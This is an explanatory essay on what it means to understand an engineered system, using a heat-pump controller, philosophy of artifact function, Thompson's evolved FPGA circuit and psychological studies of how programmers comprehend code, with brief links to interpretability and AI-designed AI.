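# Kinds and levels of understanding an engineered system

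## Four questions about an engineered system

An engineered system is anything built or trained to serve a purpose, from a valve to a neural network. Depending on a person's task, understanding such a system can mean knowing what it does, how it works, why its designers made it that way, or how to change it safely. A person can have one of these kinds of understanding and lack another. Philosophers, psychologists of programming, security evaluators and human factors researchers (who study how people work with machines) have each examined some of the differences between them. These differences are relevant to the oversight of AI, meaning people's ability to judge, correct or stop an AI system on good grounds, because AI systems now help design other AI systems.

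An invented example makes the four kinds easier to tell apart. A controller runs a heat pump that warms one room, and it follows three rules:

- It switches the pump on when the room is below 19 °C.
- It switches the pump off when the room is above 21 °C.
- It never restarts the pump within five minutes of stopping it.

The hardware consists of a temperature sensor, a chip with a short program, and a relay, a switch that the chip can open and close. Between 19 and 21 °C, the controller leaves the pump as it is, whether running or idle. The third rule overrides the first, so if someone opens a window and the room drops to 18 °C two minutes after the pump has stopped, the pump stays off for three more minutes.

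| Question | What a person who can answer it is able to do | Answer for the controller |
|---|---|---|
| What does it do? | Predict its behaviour | It keeps the room at roughly 19 to 21 °C, and now and then leaves a cold room unheated for a few minutes |
| How does it work? | Explain how the parts produce the behaviour | The program compares the sensor reading with two stored temperatures, checks the time since the last stop, and opens or closes the relay |
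| Why did its designers make it that way? | Justify the design against its alternatives | With a single switching temperature the pump would start and stop at every small fluctuation, so there are two; the five-minute wait protects the compressor |
| How can someone change it safely? | Modify it without causing harm | Move the two temperatures, but keep them well apart; lengthen the wait if need be; shorten it only if something else protects the compressor |

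The middle column defines each kind of understanding by an ability because the feeling of having understood is unreliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) recounts that philosophers of science long distrusted the notion of understanding because a bad explanation can satisfy people as much as a good one. The entry also contrasts understanding with knowing single facts. A person can know that it is raining and know almost nothing about why. Likewise, a person can recite the controller's three rules without seeing how they bear on each other.

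### Deleting the five-minute rule

Suppose a programmer takes over the controller's software. She reads every line and can predict what the pump will do at any temperature, so she can answer the first two questions. Then a customer complains that his room was cold while the pump stood idle. Within minutes, she finds that the wait is the cause. The code has no comment explaining the wait's purpose, the thermostat works without it, and removing it makes the program shorter, so she deletes it.

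For weeks nothing goes wrong. A room normally takes much longer than five minutes to cool from 21 to 19 °C, so the rule had hardly ever taken effect. In *What Is HVAC Short Cycling?*, an article for the manufacturer Trane, Fonda notes that a system may stay off for hours between runs in mild conditions. Ordinary tests would pass with or without the rule. Then a householder moves the sensor to a shelf between the warm-air outlet and a draughty door. The reading climbs past 21 °C soon after the pump starts and falls below 19 °C soon after it stops, so the pump restarts within a minute, again and again, until the compressor fails.

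The compressor squeezes the refrigerant, the fluid that carries the heat, from a low-pressure side to a high-pressure side. When it stops, the two pressures take a few minutes to equalize. According to *Individual Room Control Applications*, part of an engineering manual on automatic control, a heat pump must not restart until the pressures are equal, and frequent restarts may damage the compressor. The manual says that timers in some heat pumps delay the restart by three to five minutes. The manufacturer Carrier explains in a thermostat manual that restarting too early makes the compressor start under load, which can trip its thermal limit.

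None of this is in the invented program, which handles temperatures and times and has no variable for pressure. The reason for the rule lies in the compressor, which the program only switches on and off. Reading the code more carefully would therefore not have helped the programmer, but talking to the person who chose the compressor might have.

Manufacturers guard against this kind of change. Carrier's menu only allows a minimum off time of 5 to 15 minutes. Honeywell Home's *Does the Lyric include compressor protection?* explains that the Lyric thermostat's wait is five minutes and that nobody can change it. An installer who has never heard of refrigerant pressure can use Carrier's menu without doing harm. He can have a little of the fourth kind of understanding and none of the third only because someone who knew the reason for the limits set them.

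### One kind without another

The engineer who chose the compressor knows why the wait exists but may not know how the program enforces it. If a colleague moved the record of the last stop into memory that a power cut erases, the pump could restart seconds after a cut, and she would not expect it. An apprentice who can trace every wire and line of code still cannot predict how often the pump will start on a January day, because that depends on the walls, windows and weather as much as on the controller.

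A householder might notice the five-minute pause and believe it is there to save energy. He can predict the pause perfectly, but once he has solar panels and electricity to spare, he will ask an installer to remove it. Someone can predict what a system does and still be wrong about the reason for it, and the false belief does no damage until somebody acts on it.

These gaps occur in real software teams. In a blog post, Storey (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, described a student team that was building a product quickly over one semester. By the seventh or eighth week, the students could not make simple changes without breaking something unexpected. They blamed messy code, but when she questioned them, none could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. This is one teacher's recollection of one team, so it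 is weak evidence of how common the problem is. In this case, though, the students lacked both the second and third kinds of understanding, and they had also lost the ability to make changes.

A single person does not need all four. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), Storey's longer treatment, argues that no individual has to understand a whole software system, provided that the team together understands enough to change it safely. How much is enough depends on the work. In *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues give a working definition of cognitive debt, a recent term among programmers, as the accumulated gap between the understanding a person or team has and the understanding their present or future work requires. By that definition, the householder has no cognitive debt as long as he only wants a warm room, but the programmer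 had some as soon as she opened the file to edit the third rule.

### Two senses of "why"

"Why did the pump not start at 7:03?" has two good answers. One is that it had stopped at 7:01 and the timer still had three minutes to run. The other is that the designers wanted to spare the compressor. The first gives the cause of a behaviour and belongs to the question of how the system works. The second gives the reason for a design choice, and only this second sense is meant in the third of the four questions. (Engineers call the recorded or remembered reasons for a design its design rationale.)

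The programmer had asked why the room was cold and found an excellent answer in the first sense, which may be what misled her.

If a corroded relay keeps the pump from starting, the failure has a cause but no reason, because nobody chose it. A reason can also lapse while the cause remains. If the compressor is replaced with one that tolerates starting under pressure, the timer will still delay the pump, though the delay is no longer needed. Still, a reason for a design usually includes causal knowledge. "The wait protects the compressor" combines the goal of making the compressor last with a fact about what an early restart does to it. A person needs to know both to judge whether the rule is still worth having.

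Writers on AI often don't specify which sense of "why" they mean. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes interpretability, the research that explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal workings, as methods for understanding why a model produced a given output. This is "why" in the first sense. If that research succeeded completely, people would be in the same position as the programmer before she deleted the rule. They would have a full account of the mechanism but would still need to find the reasons.

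### Kinds and levels

The four kinds of understanding are not ranked. Knowing the reason for the wait is not a higher grade of knowing how the timer counts, although a person can be better or worse at any of the four. A level, by contrast, is a place in an ordering, and places in three quite different orderings are called levels.

The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen distinguished five levels of description, from a system's purpose down to its physical parts. Lorin's *Up and down the abstraction hierarchy* illustrates them with a car's accelerator. The top level describes its purpose, which is to make the car go faster, and the bottom level includes details such as where the motor sits and what it consists of. Every level describes the same car, and a person looking for a fault moves up and down between them.

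Human factors researchers distinguish three levels of awareness that a person can have at a particular moment: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next. The Common Criteria, an international standard for judging the security of IT products, instead defines levels of evidence for an evaluation. Its seven evaluation assurance levels set how much evidence about a product an evaluator has to examine.

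A high level of description, awareness or evidence does not imply a high level of the other two. A householder who reads 18.5 °C on the display, remembers that the pump stopped two minutes ago and expects it to start in three has reached the top level of awareness, but he may not know that the controller contains a relay. An evaluator with the source code and all the design documents can have evidence of a very high grade without knowing whether the pump in that room is running. Nor does a description in terms of parts outrank one in terms of purpose. The programmer knew every line of the program but not the purpose of one rule. Saying that someone understands a system "at a high level" therefore means little until the speaker adds whether the level is one of description, awareness or evidence.

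### Mental models

A mental model is an internal representation of a system that a person uses to explain and predict it. In their review *On Looking into the Black Box*, Rouse and Morris (1985) define mental models as what lets people describe a system's purpose and form, explain how it functions and what state it is in, and predict its future states. The householder who hears the pump stop and thinks that it will be off for a while is using one. A mental model need not involve calculation, since remembered facts also count. It can also be untidy, and one psychologist they cite describes people's understanding of systems as messy, sloppy and incomplete. Researchers cannot observe mental models directly and have to infer them from behaviour. Rouse and Morris admit that "mental model" risks becoming another word for knowledge, and that their own definition does not entirely remove that risk.

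Their definition does cover one kind of "why", namely why a system exists. Everyone in the story knows that the heat pump exists to warm the room. Why one rule inside it exists is a narrower question, and a mental model can be good enough for describing, explaining and predicting without containing the answer.

People can also lose their mental model of something they made themselves. The programmer Willison (2026) tried having AI tools write entire features for his projects and did not review the code. He reports that this worked surprisingly well, but that he no longer has a firm mental model of what the projects can do or how they work, and that each new feature is harder to reason about than the last. Even the first question has become difficult for him to answer, although the software runs.

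### Trained networks and AI-designed AI

Willison could still read his code, given enough patience, but reading code is not enough to understand a trained neural network. A neural network consists of many simple arithmetic steps joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called its weight, that sets how strongly one step affects the next. People write the program that performs the arithmetic and the procedure that trains the network, but they don't choose the final weights. In a common form of training, the procedure feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. OpenAI writes, "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) states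 that the developers do not understand how their models do most of the things they do.

The heat pump controller could be a trained network. Its makers would train it without giving it rules, by running it in simulated rooms and scoring it on comfort, electricity use and compressor wear. After training, it may well leave the pump off for about five minutes after each stop, but it has no line containing the number five that a programmer could read or delete. People can still find out what it does by watching it. They can also inspect all its inner workings, but only as a long list of numbers that means nothing to them. The third question has one kind of answer for the training setup and another for the wait. The makers can give their reasons for the scoring and the simulated rooms, but the wait has only a cause, which is that early restarts scored badly. To change the wait, they would have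 to retrain the network or adjust its weights, then check that nothing else had changed.

AI-designed AI is an AI system whose code, training method or architecture (the layout of the network) was largely chosen by other AI systems. The term is narrower than the automation of AI research and development, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University defines as any use of AI that accelerates progress in that work. An engineer who lets an AI tool finish her lines of code is automating a little of her research, but the system is still her design. CSET reports that the leading companies already use AI to speed up their research, but this doesn't show how much of a present-day system AI has designed.

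For the trained controller, people could ask whoever chose the score why it included wear to the compressor. If another AI system had chosen the score, they would have to look for the reason in whatever record that system left, or work it out from the result.

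## Function, structure and the designer's intention

When no one has recorded a designer's reasons, people have to work out from the system itself what it and its parts are for. How much they can work out depends on how a thing's purpose relates to its physical make-up. Philosophers at Delft University of Technology built a research programme around this relation. In *The Dual Nature of Technical Artifacts*, Kroes and Meijers (2002) start from designed physical objects such as screwdrivers and skyscrapers, which they call technical artifacts. In their view, every such object has a dual nature. It is a physical thing that obeys the laws of nature, and it also has a function, which refers to the purposes of the people who design and use it.

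Some philosophers treat function as more than another physical property because people judge artifacts by how well they perform it, as when a screwdriver does its job well or badly. In *Technical Functions as Dispositions* (2001), Kroes points out that it makes sense to call a car good or bad but not an oxygen molecule, because the molecule as such has no function. A description of a thing's structure (its parts and how they connect, without reference to purpose) gives no grounds for calling it good or bad. But a factory couldn't build a screwdriver from the description "something that tightens and loosens screws", so engineers need both structural and functional descriptions.

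### What the structure leaves open

In *Technological Explanations* (1998), Kroes argues that nobody can deduce a description of an artifact's structure from a description of its function, or the reverse. De Ridder (2006), in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, sums up the argument with a clock and a pencil. A clock is anything that keeps time, so someone who knows only that an object is a clock can't deduce whether it contains a spring, a quartz crystal or sand. Conversely, someone who had never come across pencils could fully describe the structure of one, as a six-inch hexagonal stick of wood with a lead inside, and still be unable to deduce that it is for writing. She might discover that it can be used for writing, but it can also be used for stirring paint, so knowing its possible uses wouldn't tell her which one it is for.

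The argument is hard to dispute for the clock, but for the pencil it depends on taking "deduce" strictly. Archaeologists often reconstruct the use of a stone tool from its shape, and Kroes accepts that they succeed. He classes their reasoning as abduction, which means adopting a hypothesis because it would explain what they see. Abduction can go wrong because one structure can serve several functions, so a thing's structure is sometimes good evidence of its function but cannot prove it.

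Kroes's longer example is the Newcomen engine, an early steam engine that drained mines from about 1712. When the steam valve opens, steam fills a cylinder and the piston rises. The valve closes, and a jet of cold water condenses the steam, leaving a partial vacuum. Atmospheric pressure then pushes the piston down, which tips a large beam and lifts the pump rods. Anyone who follows these steps can deduce that the rods will move up and down, but not that the engine is for moving them. If the owner couples the beam to a flywheel to drive spinning machines, the engine's function changes, but every step of the explanation is still true. The moon's motion likewise explains the tides, but making tides is not the moon's function.

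A complete list of specifications would not close the gap. Suppose that anything with function F must have certain physical properties S1 to Sn, as an engine for mine pumps must deliver a certain kind of stroke:

F(x) → S1(x), …, Sn(x)

An engineer who finds an object y with all of these properties still cannot conclude that y has function F. That would be affirming the consequent, like concluding that it has rained because the street is wet.

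### Explaining how, and saying what for

Engineers nevertheless connect structure and function every day. Kroes suggests that they do so through rules of action. If running the engine makes the rods move, then a person who wants the rods to move should run the engine, and in that context the engine becomes a means to an end. De Ridder objects that such rules are too easy to find. A person can use an electric guitar to play music or to smash loudspeakers, so there is a valid rule for each use, and neither rule shows which use is the guitar's function.

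De Ridder thinks Kroes wants a single explanation both to state when a person is entitled to say that a thing has a certain function and to show how its structure enables it to fulfil that function. A mechanism can explain only the second, and an engineer can give that explanation from the top down or from the bottom up. In the top-down approach, she splits the behaviour of the heat pump controller into simpler behaviours (measuring, comparing, timing, switching) and then names the part that performs each. In the bottom-up approach, she starts with the materials and layout of the parts and shows how their combined behaviour warms the room. De Ridder considers the top-down explanation good in many contexts, even though it leaves the physics of the parts unexplained.

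Neither direction explains why warming the room counts as the function, when the pump also hums, uses electricity and takes up space. For that, De Ridder looks outside the object, to its designers and users. He borrows a theory from his colleagues Houkes and Vermaas, on which a person may ascribe a function to an object if three conditions hold:

- She believes that the object has the relevant capacity, and that this capacity helps a plan for using the object to succeed.
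- She can justify these beliefs.
- The people who developed the plan selected the object for that capacity and told others about the plan.

Reading the box can be enough to justify a buyer's belief about what a laser pointer is for, even if the buyer has no idea how it works. But some justification is necessary, so a designer can't turn a heap of matchsticks into a spacecraft just by intending it to be one.

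De Ridder presents this as a refutation of Kroes, and it does undermine the claim that technological explanations are a special kind. But de Ridder accepts Kroes's negative result that examining the object alone will not reveal which of its many capacities is its function.

Kroes also distinguishes explanations of this sort from functional explanations, which instead explain why a part is there by what it is for. For example, the body has a heart in order to pump blood, and the controller has a timer in order to protect the compressor. For a designed part, such an explanation is shorthand for a historical claim, in this case that an engineer expected the timer to protect the compressor and included it for that reason. The explanation leaves out how the timer works, and it is false if the engineer included the timer for some other reason, even if the timer protects the compressor well.

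### Function as a role in a larger system

Hearts have no designer, so biologists who say that a heart is for pumping need an account of function that doesn't rely on a designer's intention. In *Functional Analysis* (1975), the philosopher Robert Cummins equates a part's function with what it contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it. An analyst picks a capacity, such as the body's capacity to circulate blood, breaks it into simpler capacities and finds the parts that supply them.

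Suppose the controller's relay clicks when it closes. The designer never intended the click, so it has no function if function depends on the designer's intention. But a blind householder may rely on the click to know that the heating has come on. Cummins's account can cover uses like this that no designer foresaw, because the click has a function in an analysis of how the householder keeps track of his heating.

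Cummins's account fits artifacts less well in other respects. Kroes (2012), in *Technical artefacts*, notes that it gives functions only to components, never to a whole system, which is awkward for a theory of things people make for a purpose. He also doubts that it avoids relying on human intentions, because every function is relative to somebody's analysis. In a passage quoted in Kroes's 2001 paper, Cummins holds that something whose function in a system is to pump must be able to pump there. A pump that has seized up would then no longer have that function, so its failure to pump would not count as a malfunction.

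### What counts as broken

A seized pump obeys the laws of physics just as a working one does. It counts as broken because it doesn't do what its function requires. A device keeps its function even when it can no longer perform it, so a worn-out light bulb, in De Ridder's example, is still for giving light. To find the fault in a broken device, a repairer needs to know how its parts were supposed to behave so that she can see where they deviate.

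De Ridder illustrates the point with his car. If it doesn't start one morning, he can claim that it ought to, because it has been starting in the morning for more than a year and because competent engineers designed it as a means of transport. If the engine's drone has always lulled a child to sleep and one day fails to, he has much weaker grounds for complaint. A function can survive only so much damage. Kroes observes that a telephone with a loose wire is plausibly still a telephone, but one smashed to pieces is not.

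The customer who found his room cold and the pump idle thought something had malfunctioned. The pump was failing to serve the purpose of warming the room, but the controller was correctly serving the purpose of the timer.

Knowing a thing's function also helps people predict what it will do, by assuming that it works as designed. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this the design stance. Someone who sets an alarm clock for seven can expect it to ring at seven without knowing what is inside. The prediction fails if the clock is broken, if the user is wrong about its design, or if the user puts it in conditions that its designers didn't plan for, as happened when the householder put the temperature sensor between a warm-air outlet and a draughty door. The user then has to predict from the thing's physical make-up and the laws of nature, which Dennett calls the physical stance. This takes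 more work and requires knowing the structure.

### Intentions that have nothing to do with function

The design stance can also mislead someone who assumes that every feature helps the device do its job. In *The functional bias of the dual nature of technical artefacts program*, Vaesen (2011) accepts that artifacts have a physical and an intentional side, but objects that the Delft philosophers reduce the intentional side to function. Designers have other aims that also shape the product.

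His clearest case is a shop scale. The British firm W&T Avery introduced its model 1770 in 1983 and replaced it in 1986 with the A600, which did the same job. The engineers had cut the main components from eight to four and made them all fit onto the base from directly above, so the scale was cheaper to assemble and needed less space for assembly. Studying how the scale weighs things would not reveal the reason for the new layout. BMW similarly chose joints that can be undone because it wanted to recover parts from scrapped cars, though permanent joints would hold a car together just as well. American manufacturers adopted the screw thread that William Sellers designed in 1864 because it was easier to make than the older British thread, not because it fastened better.

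Vaesen also cites the Tricho System of the 1920s, which removed facial hair with X-rays. It fulfilled its function but gave people skin cancer. A defender of the Delft programme could reply that the system's function should have been *safe* hair removal. Vaesen answers that a razor must also not electrocute its user or be as loud as an aeroplane, and that a function that included everything a razor must not do would be endless.

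Another of his examples is less convincing. Microsoft released Windows 95 with an estimated 13,000 known defects because it wanted to reach the market early. That is an aim other than function, but Microsoft only tolerated the defects and did not design them in. The other examples are enough to show that the reason for a part's design may lie in how the product is made or scrapped.

### A circuit that nobody drew

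In all of these examples, somebody had intentions about the parts, but *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a device that had a function even though nobody had planned its parts. Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose small cells can be reconfigured and reconnected by software. He wanted a circuit that would tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and at 0 volts for the other. It could use only a corner of 10 by 10 cells, with no clock and no outside components. This was hard because each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while a single cycle of the tones lasts around a hundred thousand times as long.

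A string of 1,800 bits fixed what each cell did and which neighbours it was connected to. Thompson's program started with 50 random strings. It loaded each one into the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored it by how much the average output voltage differed between the two tones. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The program made the other 49 by recombining strings, with a preference for high scorers, and flipping a few bits at random.

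The best of the first 50 circuits put out a constant 5 volts whatever input it received. After 220 generations, the best one more or less copied its input. By generation 3,500 the output looked right on the oscilloscope, and by about 4,100 the last stray spikes had gone. The run took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on another project.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson had a program pick cells at random and hold their outputs constant. If performance dropped, the program released the cell. By his count, the working circuit used only 32 of the 100 cells. Some of the cells he could not hold constant without hurting performance had no connected path to the circuit's output. In one case, performance collapsed when he held constant an output that led to no other cell. He suspected that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic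 coupling.

The design stance fails here in an unusual way. The chip's makers meant the cells to serve as logic gates, and if that is all they do, an unconnected cell cannot affect anything. But the program scored only the output, so any physical effect that improved the score could survive, whether or not the makers intended it.

The circuit as a whole has a function even if functions require intentions, because Thompson set the task and the test. Nobody intended any particular cell to do anything, so only an analysis like Cummins's can give it a function. The same is true of malfunction. At 43 °C, the output for the 10 kHz tone repeatedly drops to zero for a moment, which is a fault in a tone detector. Thompson thought it unreasonable to expect more, since the circuit had evolved at roughly 26 to 36 °C. But nobody could have named the cell at fault, because nobody had specified what any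 cell should do.

Thompson could answer the first of the four questions well. At the temperature at which it evolved, the final circuit outputs a steady 5 volts for input frequencies above about 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for those below about 1.6 kHz. At frequencies in between, its output switches rapidly between the two voltages.

How the circuit works was only partly clear even after a much longer investigation. According to *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics*, a later paper on the same circuit, nothing in the circuit changes during the high half of each input cycle, except in the first few tens of nanoseconds. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the end of that half, the output depends on how long the half lasted. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced this. The investigators guessed that some unidentified part of the chip slowly charges or discharges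 during the high half. They could explain how the rest of the circuit turns this tiny effect into a steady output, and found that the unconnected cells lie along signal paths whose delays are critical. Even without knowing the whole mechanism, they had good grounds to conclude that the circuit was very unlikely to start misbehaving after long use, because each high half-cycle resets it to the same logical state.

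The third question can be answered for the experiment. Thompson scored average voltages because earlier attempts, which had checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1, had failed. The cells have no answer of that kind. Cummins denies that function can explain why a structure is present in an evolved system, but *Functional Analysis and Etiology* argues that it can. Thompson's circuit partly supports the second view, since a setting that raised the score survived partly because of what it did. But this is a cause of the setting's presence rather than a designer's reason for it, because nobody compared the setting with an alternative and preferred it. Settings that made no difference could also survive.

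Thompson could change the circuit by letting evolution continue. When he moved the final population to another region of the chip, the circuit that had been best lost about 7 per cent of its score, but after 100 more generations the population had recovered perfect performance. Changing the circuit by hand was riskier. Holding any one of certain cells in the top left corner constant did too little harm for the automatic test to detect, but holding all of them constant did noticeable damage. For those cells, Thompson had to watch the oscilloscope for several minutes after each change.

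## How programmers understand code

Unlike the cells of Thompson's evolved circuit, each line of an ordinary computer program is there because a programmer intended it to do something. Anyone who takes over the program has to work out those intentions from the code. Pennington (1986), in *Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations In Expert Comprehension of Computer Programs*, cites an estimate that professional programmers spent more than half their time modifying and updating existing programs, usually written by someone else. She wanted to find out what mental representations these programmers have of a program after reading its code.

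### One program, four descriptions

Pennington's example is a 15-line program in COBOL, a business language that resembles English. The program reads a file of clients with their orders for the month. It works out the average order over all clients and the average over those who ordered something, but prints only the second. If four clients order 10, 0, 20 and 0 units, the averages are 7.5 and 15, and the program prints 15. Pennington describes the program in four ways, which she takes from the formal methods that computer scientists use to analyse programs.

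| Description | The client program in these terms | Easy to see | Hard to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Work out two averages and print one; for each average, add up the orders, count the clients and divide | What each calculation is for | How the program does it, for instance whether it goes through the file once or twice |
| Data flow | The file supplies two counts and a sum, from which the program computes the averages | Everything that happens to one quantity | The full order of the steps, and which of them serve the same goal |
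| Control flow | Set the totals to zero; read clients and update the totals until the file ends; divide; print | What happens next | Where else the program uses a quantity, and what a step is for |
| Condition and action | If this client ordered nothing, add one to the count of inactive clients; if the file has ended, stop reading | What the program does in a given situation, and which situations lead to a given action | The order of the steps, and the goals |

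All four descriptions are true of the same code. A reader may want to know what would go wrong if the program miscounted its clients. In a data-flow diagram, she can follow the count to both averages. A flowchart shows control flow, so she would have to search it for every mention of the count.

Recipes have the same problem. In Pennington's recipe for spaghetti carbonara, the cheese comes out of the refrigerator, and then half of it goes to the table and half into the egg mixture. Numbered instructions scatter these events among the steps for boiling the water and preparing the noodles. Pennington argues that clear instructions are hard to write partly because no layout can highlight every kind of relation at once.

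### What 80 professionals remembered

Any of these descriptions of a program may or may not resemble what a programmer remembers. Pennington compared two theories. In the first, readers group lines into units of control flow, which have only three basic types: a sequence of steps, a loop that repeats until some condition holds, and a choice between alternatives. In the second, readers recognise plans, which are standard patterns of code that achieve something, such as keeping a running total. An experienced programmer may know hundreds or thousands of plans.

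Theories based on plans and theories based on control flow group the same lines of code differently. For example, a program might set a running total to zero before a loop, add to it inside the loop and use it in a division afterwards. Those lines belong to one plan but to three units of control flow. Pennington had expected programmers' understanding to be dominated by goals and data flow, which plans bring together.

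Pennington tested 80 professional programmers with an average of about ten years of professional experience. Half worked mainly in COBOL and half in FORTRAN, an older language for scientific and engineering work. She adapted eight 15-line texts from programs in use around Chicago. Each programmer studied each text for four and a half minutes and answered six yes-or-no questions about it, 48 in all, without being able to look at the text.

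| Kind of question | Example, reworded from the client program | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Single operations | Does the program set the total of orders to zero? | 15% |
| Control flow | Does the program count the last record in the file? | 21% |
| Data flow | Does the number of clients affect the average for those who ordered? | 28% |
| States | When the program reaches its exit, does the record number have a particular known value? | 30% |
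| Function | Will the program compute an average? | 34% |

Guessing would produce about 50 per cent wrong answers, so the programmers' knowledge of function was rather poor. Pennington's function questions asked only what a piece of code accomplishes, never why anyone wanted an average or chose this way of computing it. The COBOL programmers had particular trouble with these questions. The FORTRAN programmers found function easier than data flow or states, but harder than control flow.

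Some questions may have been harder than others, but Pennington also used a recognition test, which avoids this problem. After the last study period for each text, the programmers saw 22 lines of code one at a time and pressed a key to indicate whether each had been in the text. The test relies on priming, in which recalling one item makes others close to it in memory easier to recall for a short time.

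One line in Pennington's recognition test sets the total of orders to zero. Some programmers saw it right after the line that reads the first record, which belongs to the same opening sequence. Others saw it right after the line that adds an order to the total, which belongs to the same plan but is inside the loop. On average, programmers recognised a line 105 milliseconds faster when the line shown just before it came from the same control-flow unit than when it came from the same plan. Pennington had balanced the pairs for distance in the text, repeated names and similar wording, so these are unlikely to explain the difference.

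A typical correct response took about two and a half seconds, so the difference was only about 4 per cent. It was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level when Pennington tested whether it would hold for other programmers, but narrowly missed that level when she tested whether it would hold for other lines of code. The result suggests that control flow links lines in memory more strongly than plans do, but it can't show that plans play no part, because she had no neutral line for comparison. The difference was larger, at 237 milliseconds, among the quarter of programmers who had understood the texts best, so organising code by control flow is apparently not a sign of weak understanding.

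### Before and after a modification

For her second study, Pennington invited back only the 40 programmers who had scored in the top and bottom quarters. They had 45 minutes to study a 200-line program that a Chicago firm was using to track the space for cables in a building under design. Pennington told them that the programmer who normally looked after it was going on holiday and would return after the 45 minutes to explain an urgent change. They then summarised the program, answered 20 questions and spent up to 30 minutes making the change, which was to produce an additional output file and a list of exceptions. Finally, they summarised the program again and answered 20 similar questions.

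After the study period, the programmers made the fewest errors on control flow, slightly more on data flow, and the most on function and states. Pennington also classified 57 per cent of the statements in their summaries as procedural (the program reads a file, compares records, searches a table) and only 13 per cent as being about function. After the modification, the programmers did best on data flow and function, and they made more errors on control flow than before.

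The shift was stronger among the half who thought aloud while they worked. Pennington infers that the demands of the task caused the shift, rather than the extra time. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because all 40 people worked on the modification, and no comparison group kept reading for another half-hour instead.

### A model of the code and a model of the world

Pennington noticed that the two kinds of statement in the summaries also differed in vocabulary. Programmers mostly mentioned cables, spaces and buildings when they wrote about function, and files and searches when they wrote about procedure. To explain this, she used van Dijk and Kintsch's 1983 theory of how people understand ordinary texts.

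In their theory, a reader forms two connected representations. The textbase represents the text's content and organisation, and the situation model represents what the text is about. Someone who has read directions to a railway station needs only a textbase to repeat them. If a road is closed, she needs a situation model, in this case a mental map of the streets, to find another way. Burkhardt, Détienne and Wiedenbeck explain in *Object-Oriented Program Comprehension* that the theory treats forming the textbase as largely automatic. Building the situation model is optional and takes inference and knowledge of the subject.

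The equivalent of the textbase for code is the program model, a programmer's representation of what the code does step by step, including single operations and control flow. The situation model is the programmer's representation of what the code is about in the world and what goals it serves there. Researchers in this tradition usually count data flow as part of the situation model too. This is a little awkward, because whether one variable affects another is a fact about the program, and a reader can establish it without knowing anything about the program's subject.

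The programmer who deleted the heat pump's five-minute rule had an excellent program model. Her situation model included a room that warms and cools, but not the compressor's need to stay off between runs, which she could not have learned from the code. Reading every line can be enough to complete a program model, but a situation model also depends on what the reader knows about the world.

### Moving between the two

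In her second study, reported in *Expert Programmer Comprehension of Computer Programs*, Pennington (1986) analysed what programmers said as they studied the cable program. Both models matter, but the best comprehenders stood out by how they connected them, which she calls cross-referencing. After working out a procedure in the code, they translated it into a statement about cables and buildings. If the statement made no sense, they went back to the code to find their mistake. They also used what they knew about the building to predict what the code should contain, then checked whether it did.

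The poorest comprehenders mostly concentrated on either the code or the building. Some followed the listing in great detail but rarely asked why the program needed a particular action. They understood the details but later made mistakes about larger purposes. Others jumped to a conclusion about the building from a variable name or a single action. They made many errors about the program's purpose, and a few told what Pennington calls "rather fanciful stories" about it.

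This finding comes from the half of the programmers who thought aloud, and Pennington gives no counts of how many used each strategy. She also compared people who already differed in skill, so good understanding may make cross-referencing easier as well as result from it. Still, there is good reason to think the strategy itself helps, because a mistaken belief about the code may look consistent with the rest of the code and become obvious only when the reader asks what it would mean for an actual cable.

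### Larger systems and a third model

Programmers can read a 200-line program from beginning to end, but they usually cannot do this with industrial software. Von Mayrhauser and Vans developed their integrated model of comprehension for large systems. It includes a program model, a situation model, a domain model and a store of knowledge that feeds all three. "Situation model" has a narrower meaning here than in Pennington's work. It describes the algorithm in terms that don't depend on the programming language, such as "this part sorts the records". The domain model represents the field in which people use the software, such as how the computers in a network exchange messages.

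The programmers Pennington studied seemed to build their understanding mainly from the code. In the integrated model, a person can start with any of the three models and switch whenever it helps. A programmer reading line by line may spot a familiar clue, guess that the code is sorting something, and look for further signs of sorting. If she then comes across lines she doesn't recognise, she goes back to working out what each one does.

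Vans, von Mayrhauser and Somlo observed four professional programmers tracking down or fixing real faults in systems of at least 40,000 lines for *Program understanding behavior during corrective maintenance of large-scale software* (1999). The programmers thought aloud during sessions that typically lasted two hours. The researchers identified 1,485 actions, such as forming a hypothesis or examining the next part of the code, and assigned 38 per cent of them to the program model, 29 per cent to the situation model and 33 per cent to the domain model. The programmers switched between models 562 times, or roughly once every two or three actions.

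The programmers divided their attention differently depending on what they already knew. One was expert in the programming language but new to communication protocols, the subject of the software, and only 14 per cent of his actions belonged to the domain model. For another, who knew both the subject and the code from earlier work, it was 47 per cent. With only one person of each kind, these figures illustrate an effect of experience but can't establish it. The researchers also took their categories from the three-part model, so they could hardly have found that programmers use two models or five. The frequent switching is more informative, because under the same categories a programmer could have finished with one model before turning to the next.

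Vans and colleagues also report that the programmers mainly wanted to know what the software did and how, rather than why someone had built it that way. Only two of the programmers' 77 domain-level hypotheses were about design decisions or modifications. This focus is often sensible for people looking for a fault, though it was not enough for the heat pump programmer.

### Programs organised around objects

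COBOL and FORTRAN programs of Pennington's time were mainly sequences of instructions, which may be why their readers remembered sequences. Object-oriented code consists largely of classes, which are templates for objects that combine data with operations on that data. Many classes represent things in the world, such as a professor or a course. Advocates of this style have claimed that it matches how people naturally think about problems. If so, even a beginner should find it easy to build a situation model.

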